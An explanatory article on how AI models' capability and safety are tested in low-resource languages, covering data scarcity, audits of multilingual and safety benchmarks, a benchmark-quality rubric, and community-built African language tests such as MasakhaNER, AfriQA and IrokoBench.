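# Capability and safety evaluation of AI models in low-resource languages

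## Low-resource languages, benchmarks and safety training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text and can converse in dozens of languages. Developers and outside researchers test their capability, meaning whether they can do tasks such as translating a sentence, solving a sum or answering questions about a passage. They also test the models' safety, which in this field mostly means whether a model declines to help with something harmful, such as building a weapon. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most of these tests exist in English and a few other major ones.

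Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, few labelled datasets (collections in which people have marked the correct answers) or few research institutions working on it. The definition does not depend on the number of speakers, and some low-resource languages have tens or even hundreds of millions of them.

### Three kinds of scarcity

"Low-resource" is a loose term. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, identified four aspects of "resourcedness" behind it and recommended that researchers name the resource they mean. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) distinguish three kinds of scarcity, a division useful for discussing evaluation. Data scarcity is a shortage of training text, which researchers usually gauge by a language's share of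 web archives or its number of Wikipedia articles. Evaluation scarcity is a shortage of tests designed for the language. Institutional scarcity is a shortage of people and organisations that could supply the text or the tests.

A language can be short of digital text and still have decent tests, or the reverse. Bengali, for example, has about 230 million native speakers, but researchers commonly classify it as low-resource because it has so little digital data for a language of that size. Yet Mustafa and Wu count it, with Arabic and Indonesian, among the languages with the most extensive tests written by native speakers. They observe that such tests tend to appear where institutions have invested.

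The number of people who speak a language is generally a weak guide to how much attention it gets from AI developers. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, speaker population accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Nigerian Pidgin, with some 85 million speakers, had 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. The number of models per language drops faster after roughly the 116th-ranked language, and nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies. These counts show where developers have put effort, but a listed model may still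 perform poorly.

A lack of institutional resources can directly disrupt work on a language. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) describe such disruptions in Aya, a volunteer project that their organisation, Cohere Labs, ran to build multilingual models and data. Work on Burmese began well with 35 volunteers but stopped when civil war in Myanmar forced them to withdraw. Elsewhere, power cuts ended meetings early. The regions with the least text also often have the least access to the hardware needed to train a model, or even to evaluate one.

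*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual way of sorting languages into tiers. It places nearly 2,500 languages in six classes based on the number of labelled datasets in two standard catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text, estimated from Wikipedia pages.

| Class | Data available | Example languages | Number of languages | Speakers |
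|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Very much text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
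| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Bengali is in class 3, a middle tier, though it is usually called low-resource. This is partly because many later studies use only high-, medium- and low-resource categories, and some define them by share of web text instead. The classes also describe languages at only one point in time. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that a language can stop being low-resourced, and gives Arabic as an example. The classes are based only on data, so they don't indicate whether anyone has written a safety test in a given language.

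### African languages on the web

The scarcity of data is easiest to see in Africa, which has more than 2,000 languages. Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Only 0.057% of those pages are in an African language, and the archive's labels cover just 28 African languages, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), an article from Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria laboratory.

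*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) is a training collection filtered from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) calculated that African languages make up less than 0.5% of *FineWeb2*'s documents, excluding English. Russian alone makes up 13.3%. The report also found that 53 of the 341 Wikipedias active in June 2025 were in African languages, and that these 53 together held under 5% of all articles. By comparison, English is the language of 49.5% of websites whose language is known, according to the August 2026 count in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

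The African figures are not exactly comparable because they use different totals and partly different lists of languages (Azime and colleagues include Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, for instance). They also depend on software that identifies the language of each page and is often wrong. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native speakers label web text in 109 language varieties and found that existing tests overestimate the accuracy of such software for many languages. If the software mistakes a Hausa page for Arabic, the page drops out of the Hausa count. Errors can also inflate a count. Penedo and colleagues report that where a small language has a large relative, text in the larger language sometimes made up more than 90% of what the software had assigned to the smaller one. Even if Common Crawl's figures undercount African languages tenfold, their share would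 still be below 1%.

The available text in low-resource languages can be very narrow. In 70% of the language and script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Scripture and encyclopaedia articles contain little of the slang people use to threaten one another or ask for drugs, so a model trained on them has probably seen few examples of the language that a safety test should contain.

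### Many languages first, safety training afterwards

A model learns its languages during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Over trillions of tokens it acquires grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Peppin and colleagues point out that web collections meant to be in one language nearly always contain others, so most models are trained on many languages even if nobody plans it. Some of these languages make up very little of the training text. The Pretoria laboratory gathered all the open African text it could find, in 256 languages, and ended up with 18.6 billion tokens, under 1% of what a general-purpose model trains on.

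A model can still do more in a low-resource language than the amount of training text would suggest, because behaviour learned in one language partly carries over to another. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

Pretraining alone yields a model that continues text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good answers, which are almost entirely in English, according to Peppin and colleagues. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. In another, Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Both rely mainly on English data, according to Mustafa and Wu. In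 October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag still described safety training as heavily focused on English in *How I Aligned Your Model*. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour from a model so that developers can fix it.

The order of these stages creates the problem. A model may learn enough Zulu in pretraining to understand a harmful request and answer it, but whether it declines depends largely on how well a habit learned from English examples carries over. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early comparison of four models, found that some of this habit carries over, but not enough to make safety work in other languages unnecessary. Translating the training data may not solve the problem either. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), safety training on low-resource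 languages brought little or no improvement.

A model that can barely write a language such as Fon cannot give much dangerous help in it, however poor its safety training. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often failed to respond in the right language or fell back on English when they prompted it in Fon or Bambara.

### The vocabulary of testing

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AfroBench-Lite, for example, has seven tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and translation, in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, averaged 67.0 across the African languages and 81.0 in English.

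A safety benchmark is a fixed set of inputs used to measure whether a model produces harmful content, or whether a filter catches it. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), XSafety, the benchmark behind *All Languages Matter*, has 2,800 queries on 14 safety issues in each of ten languages. The ten include Bengali and Hindi but no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. XSafety's makers had existing items translated into other languages, whereas a native-authored test is written from the start by speakers of the language. Those speakers can include code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or a sentence, which is ordinary in much of the world but rarely appears in translated items.

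A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, such as explain how to make a bomb. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a farmer's question about how to store fertiliser safely. A benchmark made only of harmful prompts cannot detect over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. Some tests use plain requests, while others use jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model answer what it was trained to refuse. ChatGPT's rate was 53% on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark with adversarial prompts grounded in Chinese values, but only 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese benchmarks. Rates from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model in the same language.

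A safety filter, or guardrail, is a separate classifier that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a widely used one. Researchers often score filters by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 80% of the messages a filter flags are harmful, but it catches only 40% of all harmful messages, its F1 is about 0.53. This is below the average of the two rates, 0.60, because the F1 formula gives more weight to the lower one.

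Human graders are slow and expensive, so many studies use an automated judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answers are harmful. Peppin and colleagues warn that such judges are probably less reliable in lower-resource languages, for the same lack of data that weakens the model under test. Poorly written answers make grading harder still. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks treat safety as a yes-or-no matter of refusal and often confuse it with a failure of basic grammar. If a judge marks a garbled reply as safe, the model's safety score improves only because it wrote the language badly.

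Capability tests in languages other than English have quality problems. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tasks in nine languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Thai, and kept 84 that could reliably compare small models. Many non-English tasks were machine translations, and some still contained English words.

### Two claims

Researchers make two main claims on this subject. The first is that few languages have tests. The second is that safety is weaker in poorly tested languages, where models answer more harmful requests, or filters miss more of them, than in English.

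Counting can settle the first claim, but the second needs measurements, and nobody can report an attack success rate for a language that has no test. The evidence for the second claim comes from languages with at least some tests, such as Bengali and Swahili, and any statement about the thousands of languages with fewer resources is an extrapolation.

Even if the second claim is true, it would not show that limited testing causes weak safety. A shortage of text could cause both, because models would learn the language poorly and researchers would have little material for tests. A shortage of institutions could also cause both. The pattern has exceptions too. In a shared task on detecting hate speech in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English, which Mustafa and Wu discuss, the best system for Bodo, the lowest-resource of the four, reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for English. The organisers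 attribute this partly to the quality of the Bodo dataset, on which annotators agreed more often. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines the internal workings of models and finds only a weak link between their handling of harmful prompts in these languages and in English, but it describes its evidence as correlational.

Testing might well improve safety, since developers can fix the failures they know about, but only if they act on the results. Showing that testing itself improves safety would take something closer to an experiment, in which researchers introduce a new safety test in only one of two languages with similar amounts of text, then compare later models in both.

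## Audits of how many languages are tested

Nobody keeps a complete list of AI tests by language, so researchers sample papers or benchmarks and count the languages in them. Several teams have published such audits since 2025. The samples range from 37 benchmarks to more than 2,000 papers, and some results seem to contradict each other. But the audits all show that low-resource languages have few tests, and the two that compare safety with capability show that safety tests are scarcer.

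### How many languages have any test

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, took the largest sample. They began with papers from 2021 to 2024 in the computational linguistics section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before publication. They used a small language model to discard papers whose abstracts looked irrelevant, then reviewed the rest by hand. This left 2,024 papers with labelled datasets in languages other than English.

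The audit excluded English-only benchmarks, but English was still the most frequent language, with close to 1,000 appearances, because so many tests include it alongside other languages. Chinese, Spanish, French and German also ranked near the top. Institutions in China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. Of these five countries, only China increased its share steadily, from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024.

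These are counts of papers, so a dataset that nobody uses counts as much as a famous one. Wu and colleagues also left out datasets for machine translation, one of the few tasks with tests in many small languages, so their sample probably undercounts the least-resourced languages.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a much smaller sample in more detail. The team, at Microsoft Research India, found 51 multilingual benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the languages, tasks and origin of the data from each benchmark's paper, then checked its entries. The 51 benchmarks contain 242 datasets in 219 languages, or about 3% of the languages people speak.

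In the April 2026 version of their paper, Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 82 of the 219 languages (37%, though the abstract gives 36%) appear in only one benchmark. Because a benchmark can bundle several datasets, fewer languages, 48 (22%), appear in only one dataset. If a model does well in one of those 48, researchers have no second dataset to check the result against. The October 2026 version mistakenly attaches the 37% to the 48 languages.

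The sample includes nearly all the languages in classes 2 to 5 of the six resource classes that Joshi, Santy and colleagues defined in 2020, but only about 3% of those in class 0 (67 of 2,191). Low-resource languages still make up most of the sample, with 143 of the 219 in the two lowest classes, but those classes are very large. These coverage figures are rough because the two teams count languages slightly differently. The newer audit has ten languages in class 5, for example, and the older one has seven.

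Coverage by region is just as uneven. The sample includes 62 languages from Sub-Saharan Africa, more than from any other region, largely because of a few projects devoted to the continent. It also includes 45 from Europe, 43 from South Asia, 14 from the Americas, nine from Central Asia, and two of the more than 1,400 spoken in Oceania.

The figure of 219 is a minimum, since another team might have picked other benchmarks. The audit also covers only multilingual benchmarks, so it excludes any dataset that is only in Amharic, for example. But even if the audit missed a few hundred languages, the great majority of the world's 7,000 would still have no test.

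### What the tests measure

A benchmark can include a language without testing anything a chatbot user would care about in that language. In Uppadhyay and colleagues' sample, the ten languages in class 5 have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. The 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three kinds, all in a single benchmark.

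To compare tasks, the team counted dataset-language pairs, so a dataset in ten languages counts as ten pairs. Translation accounts for 29% of the pairs in class 0, and sorting text by sentiment or topic accounts for another 25%. Neither task shows whether a model can follow instructions or whether it declines harmful ones.

Safety accounts for 7% of the pairs in class 5, 9% in class 4 and 1% (about two of 177) in class 0. Uppadhyay and colleagues report roughly 25 safety pairs in total, but this seems to be an error, because their breakdown by region adds up to 104 and class 5 alone would account for about 25. European languages have 51 of the 104, sub-Saharan African languages 18 and South Asian languages four. Central Asia, the Americas and Oceania have none.

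The larger total makes little difference for low-resource languages. Judging by the percentages for each class, only about 20 of the safety pairs involve the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2. Even if each pair involved a different language, about 140 of those languages would have no safety test in the sample.

Wu and colleagues also found a narrow range of tasks. In their sample, 66.5% of papers test only discriminative tasks, such as choosing the right label for a text, and 23.5% test only generative tasks, in which the model writes something. Most of the material comes from sources that are easy to collect, such as news (17.0%), social media (13.3%) and Wikipedia (9.6%), while health supplies 4.5% and law 3.8%. Safety tests usually require the model to write an answer, often on a subject like medicine or crime, so these datasets are of little use for building them.

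Some existing tests are less informative than they look because their questions have leaked into training data, a problem called contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested for it by checking whether seven recent models did suspiciously better on the original questions than on paraphrases of them. They found signs of contamination in 45.5% of model-language combinations for MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and in 21.0% for AfriMGSM, its African counterpart. For most newer tests, the figure was 2% or less. If a language has only one dataset, contamination can make all the evidence for that language unreliable.

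Their method may miss contamination in low-resource languages, though, because it relies on another language model to write the paraphrases, and that model writes worse ones in languages it handles less well. The team notes that a low contamination rate in such a language may just mean that the method missed some.

### How much safety research covers other languages

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They took every paper whose abstract contained "safe" or "safety", nearly 300 in all. After reading them, they removed 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, which left a little over 200.

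English-only papers outnumbered papers that covered any other language by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Research on other languages also grew during this period. Part of the increase in the gap comes from the growth of the field, since the difference between two counts widens when both grow at the same rate. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English.

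Smaller languages tend to appear only in papers that cover many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appears in just one, which covers about 30. A study that broad can report a score for Afrikaans but has little room to examine what harmful speech in Afrikaans is like.

Yong and colleagues also checked whether researchers say which languages they studied. They found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never name English as the language studied, while every paper on other languages names them. Without this information, someone who reads, for example, that a defence stops 95% of jailbreaks may assume that it does so in any language.

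The team chose ACL venues because they publish work on more languages than the large machine-learning conferences do, so a broader sample would probably show English even further ahead. But searching for "safe" and "safety" undercounts relevant work on low-resource languages, because much of it is about hate speech, and the search misses papers on hate speech or offensive language that use neither word. AfriHate, for instance, is a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages.

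*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely. The review followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews that is common in medicine and requires reviewers to report their search terms and account for every paper they discard. A search of three databases returned about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and a keyword filter reduced these to 242. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then judged those papers against the review's criteria and kept 70. The team checked the rejected papers, found nothing useful among them, and settled on 50 papers.

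They conclude that many low-resource languages, especially African ones, have fewer safety benchmarks than other multilingual regions. The audit from Microsoft Research India only partly supports this. In it, sub-Saharan Africa has fewer safety pairs per language (18 for 62 languages) than Southeast Asia (13 for 22), but more than South Asia (four for 43), though other researchers have built several safety datasets in Bengali and Hindi. With numbers this small, including or leaving out one dataset the size of AfriHate can reverse a ranking of regions.

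The review's search terms may also have shaped its results. The only languages they name are Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so a paper on safety in Quechua would turn up only if its abstract used a general phrase such as "low-resource languages".

### Comparing safety and capability benchmarks

Mustafa and Wu examined fewer benchmarks than the other auditors counted, but in more detail. They searched conferences, preprint servers, and government and industry reports, and collected 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Low-resource languages are the main focus of nine of the ten capability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks.

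This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers included the capability benchmarks as examples of method, and several are well-known projects on low-resource languages, such as AfriQA for African languages and AmericasNLI for indigenous languages of the Americas. A random draw of capability benchmarks would surely not have produced nine out of ten. The big languages dominate Wu and colleagues' far larger sample, most of which tests capability.

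The figure of seven out of 27 is more reliable because the researchers set out to cover a broad range of safety tests in languages other than English. They deliberately included benchmarks in larger languages to see how much of the field covers smaller ones. The 27 include two English-only tests for comparison, but without these the share would still be only 28%. The sample is skewed towards English-language venues, so it may miss tests published in, say, Indonesian or Portuguese.

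Languages from Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent from this sample, as are the indigenous languages of the Americas. The Microsoft Research India audit found two of the same gaps, with no safety tests for Central Asia or the Americas. Since the two teams chose their benchmarks independently, the overlap is better evidence of these two gaps than either count alone.

Only three of the 37 benchmarks involve speech or images. The rest use only written text, so they don't measure how well a chatbot works for people who speak to it in a language they rarely write.

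### A rubric for the quality of benchmarks

A count doesn't distinguish careful tests from careless ones, so Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions. The table defines scores of 0 and 2 and gives the average for the 27 safety benchmarks. A score of 1 falls in between, for example when a benchmark mixes native and translated data.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Safety average |
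|---|---|---|---|
| Native data | Mostly translated | Mostly from native speakers or native-language sources | 1.07 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Standard language only | A central part of the test | 0.44 |
| Scarce text | Assumes that data exist | Has a method for coping with scarcity | 1.33 |
| Cultural adaptation | Translated Western content | Local design from the start | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | Western categories everywhere | Categories from the community | 0.81 |
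| Community validation | No community involvement | Community takes part throughout | 0.78 |
| Results by language | One overall score | Full results and analysis for each language | 1.44 |
| Over-refusal | Not considered | Measured | 0.93 |
| Practical use | Academic only | In use in a live system | 0.78 |

The first three dimensions concern how faithfully a test represents the language, the next three how well it fits the culture, and the last three how useful its results are to someone running a real system. The English-only SALAD-Bench had the lowest total, 3 out of 18, and RTP-LX and RabakBench had the highest, 14. RTP-LX covers toxic language in 28 languages, and RabakBench tests safety filters on the languages of Singapore. The last two dimensions don't apply to capability benchmarks, so the totals of capability and safety benchmarks are not comparable.

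The number of languages in a benchmark does not show whether it tests for local harms. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, includes seven categories of harm specific to the country, among them regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Widely used Western lists of harms lack these categories, so a benchmark made by translating English prompts can count Indonesian among its languages without testing for any of them.

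Many of these scores call for judgement. Alisar Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Cherry Wu then rescored 12 of them without seeing the first scores, working from summaries of the evidence in each paper. They gave the same score 51% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because on a scale from 0 to 2, scores differ by more than one point only when one person gives a 0 and the other a 2. Two people choosing scores at random would come within one point 78% of the time.

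To allow for chance, the researchers calculated a weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa was 0.43, which the researchers call moderate agreement; weighted disagreement was 57% of what chance would produce.

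Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for local harm categories but only 0.21 for native data, 0.21 for dialect and code-switching, and 0.18 for practical use. Kappa can also be low when most of the scores are the same, and 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks scored 0 on dialect. The researchers settled their 48 disagreements by rechecking the papers, keeping 30 of the original scores and changing 18. They then sharpened the definitions for the weakest dimensions and applied them to all 37 benchmarks, but nobody has scored the full set a second time.

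Given this level of agreement, a gap of a point or two between two benchmarks' totals is weak evidence of a real difference. The evidence is stronger for the broad pattern that safety benchmarks usually report results by language and acknowledge that data are scarce, but rarely test dialects or text that mixes languages.

### Why the audits disagree about translation

The audits seem to contradict each other on whether most tests are translations. Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of the benchmarks in their sample involved no translation, but Mustafa and Wu describe translation from English as the main way to produce data. Whether a test is translated matters because scores on locally sourced tests match human judgements of models better than scores on translated tests do, at least in the Chinese case that Wu and colleagues examined.

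Both findings can be true because the samples are so different. The larger one spans four years of papers on many kinds of tasks, and many of its datasets label news articles or social media posts already written in the language. Labeling the sentiment of Hindi posts, for example, requires no translation. The smaller sample consists mainly of safety benchmarks, most of which cover several languages. A team that wants the same harmful prompts in ten languages will usually write them once in English and translate them.

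The unit of counting matters as well, as the two middle rows of this table show for a single sample.

| Audit | What it counts | Original | Translated | Mixed or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Benchmark papers | 61% | 33% | 6% |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Datasets | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Pairs of dataset and language | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Mustafa and Wu | Benchmarks | 22% | 5% | 73% |

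Suppose ten teams each write an original test in one language, and an eleventh translates an English test into 30 languages. Ten of the 11 datasets, or 91%, are original. But the datasets make up 40 pairs of dataset and language, and 75% of those pairs are translations. A count of datasets shows how researchers tend to work, but pairs are a better guide to what the speakers of a given language get.

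Of the 37 benchmarks in the sample, two are wholly translated, eight are wholly native-authored, 25 mix methods, and two consist of model-generated text. The claim that translation dominates therefore depends on how much of the mixed benchmarks is translated. That share can be large. For example, PolyGuard, a collection for training safety filters in 17 languages, is 77% machine-translated. But native data was among the dimensions on which the two raters agreed least, so the boundary between "mostly translated" and "mixed" is unclear.

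Only about 20% of the pairs in class 0 have native data, compared with about 40% in class 5, so tests in class 0 languages rely more on translation. Sub-Saharan Africa is a partial exception, with the highest share of native-authored tests of any region. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute this to datasets built from scratch for African languages. Only eight of the 51 benchmarks report the annotators' background, so outsiders often can't tell who wrote or labelled the text, even in original datasets.

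### Which African languages are ready for safety tests

Azime and colleagues asked which African languages a new safety benchmark should cover first. They sorted the continent's languages into four categories of "readiness".

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi, Tunisian Arabic |
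| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala, Fon |
| Foundational support needed | All the rest | Tigré, Wolaytta |

The team first checked which African languages were in FLORES-200, a translation test that covers about 200 languages, 57 of them African by the team's count. All other African languages went into the lowest category, except Nigerian Pidgin, which the team included because it has so many speakers. This left 58 entries out of more than 2,000 African languages, with Kanuri and Tamasheq each counted twice because FLORES-200 has them in two scripts.

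The team then compared the 58 languages on four criteria: the amount of text in the FineWeb2 web collection, how well Google's Gemini translated into the language from English or French, the number of speakers, and whether people speak the language in at least one country with a national AI policy. They don't give weights for combining the criteria, so another team could not reproduce the ranking exactly.

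Two of the criteria, amount of text and model performance, overlap. Across the 14 languages of AfroBench-Lite, the team found that the amount of text in FineWeb2 correlated with GPT-4o's performance relative to English, at 0.85 for sorting text by topic and 0.64 for translation. A language with plenty of text therefore tends to score well on both criteria. The team urges caution about correlations from so few languages.

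The translation scores also depend on the quality of FLORES-200. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues had people assess four languages, including Asante Twi, in FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-200. Many of the translations fell short of the benchmark's claimed 90% quality standard. Azime and colleagues themselves attribute Yoruba's low scores to known problems in FLORES. If the reference translation is wrong, a model can lose points for a good translation, which makes the language look less ready than it is.

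The team treats a national AI policy as a sign that a country may regulate AI and invest in local capacity, and a safety benchmark is more useful if some authority will act on the results. This is still the most questionable of the criteria, because a policy applies to a whole country and most African languages share their country with many others. Nigeria's policy counts equally for Hausa, in the top category, and for Nigerian Fulfulde and Kanuri, in the third. Somali presumably qualifies through Ethiopia, because Somalia is not on the list of countries with a policy.

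The criterion also separates languages poorly. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had a national AI policy, according to the 2025 survey that the team used, but 41 of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200 have speakers in at least one of those 12. People also seem to notice little difference from having a policy. Most of the native speakers and local technologists in several countries who answered the team's questionnaire were unsure or unaware of their own country's AI strategy. A better criterion might be whether a university, a company or a group of speakers is already building datasets in the language.

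The ranking favours languages that already have text and tests, so it shows where a safety benchmark would be easiest to build but is a poor guide to where speakers most need one. It also relies on models from 2024 and 2025 and on corpus statistics from mid-2025, so newer models may translate some of the "emerging" languages much better. But under the ranking's rules, better translation would not improve the category of a language that isn't in FLORES-200. Wolaytta, for example, stays in the lowest category until someone adds it to FLORES-200, even though Ethiopia, where it is spoken, has a national AI policy.

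## Capability tests built by language communities

Masakhane, a research community whose members mostly speak the languages they study, does much of the testing in African languages. Participants at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, founded it in 2019 to build machine translation for African languages. Few African researchers worked in the field at the time. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five main language-processing conferences in 2018 were African.

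### How Masakhane works

Good machine translation depends on people who write texts, translate them, choose what goes into a dataset, build the model and judge its output. Nekoto and colleagues argue that research on low-resource languages usually leaves out several of these groups, so nobody notices when a dataset is full of errors. Masakhane tried to involve speakers at every stage. It had no entry requirements or fixed roles, and its tutorials let people train a model through a web browser on Google's hardware. Someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their language could end up building the translation system. Within about a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

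Contributors also get credit as authors. Both of the community's 2020 papers list ∀, the mathematical symbol for "for all", as first author to represent all of Masakhane. *Masakhane* (2020) lists the other names in random order.

In the first year, members produced 46 translation benchmarks, most of them from English into one of 39 African languages. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of missionary texts, and did fairly well on held-out sentences from the same collection. The usual measure was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. To check whether the models did as well on other kinds of text, eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations of a COVID-19 survey and some TED talks, and the team scored each translation against its corrected version.

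The Fon model fell from 31 on the religious text to 15 on the survey, the Igbo model from 35 to 12, and the Dendi model from 22 to nearly zero. These drops understate the decline, because the survey scores compare each translation with a corrected copy of itself, which normally gives a higher score than an independent reference would. The Yoruba model rose from 39 to 86. Most languages had only one evaluator, so part of the difference between Igbo and Yoruba may come from how strict each evaluator was. Without speakers to correct the output, though, the team would have had only the religious-text scores, which were flattering for Fon, Igbo and Dendi.

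### Tests written from local text

Masakhane soon moved beyond translation with *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), a test of named entity recognition, in which a model marks the people, places, organisations and dates in a text. Its sentences come from local news outlets in ten languages, including Luo, Wolof and Nigerian Pidgin. The test therefore includes details that an English one would lack, such as Amharic script, which has no capital letters to signal a name, and six spellings of "Nigeria" across the ten languages.

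Between two and six native speakers annotated each language. They were unpaid, but all became authors of the paper. Agreement between annotators was at least 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and exactly 1 in four languages. In those four, two annotators worked on each text and had instructions to settle their differences, so the score doesn't measure how often they would have agreed independently.

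In Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues (2023), in *AfriQA*, speakers wrote the questions as well. Masakhane and Google collected more than 12,000 questions in ten languages, and paid the contributors. A team of two to six native speakers worked on each language in four stages:

1. Team members read the first 250 characters of a popular Wikipedia article in their language and wrote a question that the extract did not answer. Fon and Bemba had no Wikipedia, so those teams read French articles about Benin and English ones about Zambia.
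2. Where possible, a different team member translated the question into English or French, which also served as a check on it.
3. A search engine found Wikipedia paragraphs in English or French, and annotators marked the answer if there was one.
4. The team translated the answer back into the African language.

One Bemba question is about the capacity of the Mwanawasa Stadium in Zambia. The Swahili team mostly skipped the first stage and reused questions that an earlier project had failed to answer from Swahili text.

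Most of the questions are about African people, places and topics, which a translated American quiz would rarely include. But the answers have to come from English or French Wikipedia, so the test cannot cover local knowledge missing from those editions.

### Building IrokoBench

In 2024, most tests in African languages still involved fairly simple tasks such as labelling text. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) built *IrokoBench* to test reasoning and knowledge. It covers 16 widely spoken languages from West, East, Southern and Central Africa, plus Vai for mathematics only. It includes no Nilo-Saharan or Khoisan languages, partly because the team had a limited budget and lacked contacts with professional translators.

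The team took all its test items from three existing English tests. Each language has 600 sentence pairs for natural language inference, in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each also has 250 school mathematics problems and 500 multiple-choice questions, 100 each on elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and global facts. The team picked these five subjects because it considered them culturally neutral and easier to translate. Technical material is very hard to translate into languages such as Luganda because African schools often teach technical subjects only in English or French.

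A coordinator for each language recruited professional translators, who took about two months. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French, so their multiple-choice questions were translated twice, from English to French and then into the African language. Coordinators corrected poor sentences, and translators were paid only after this review.

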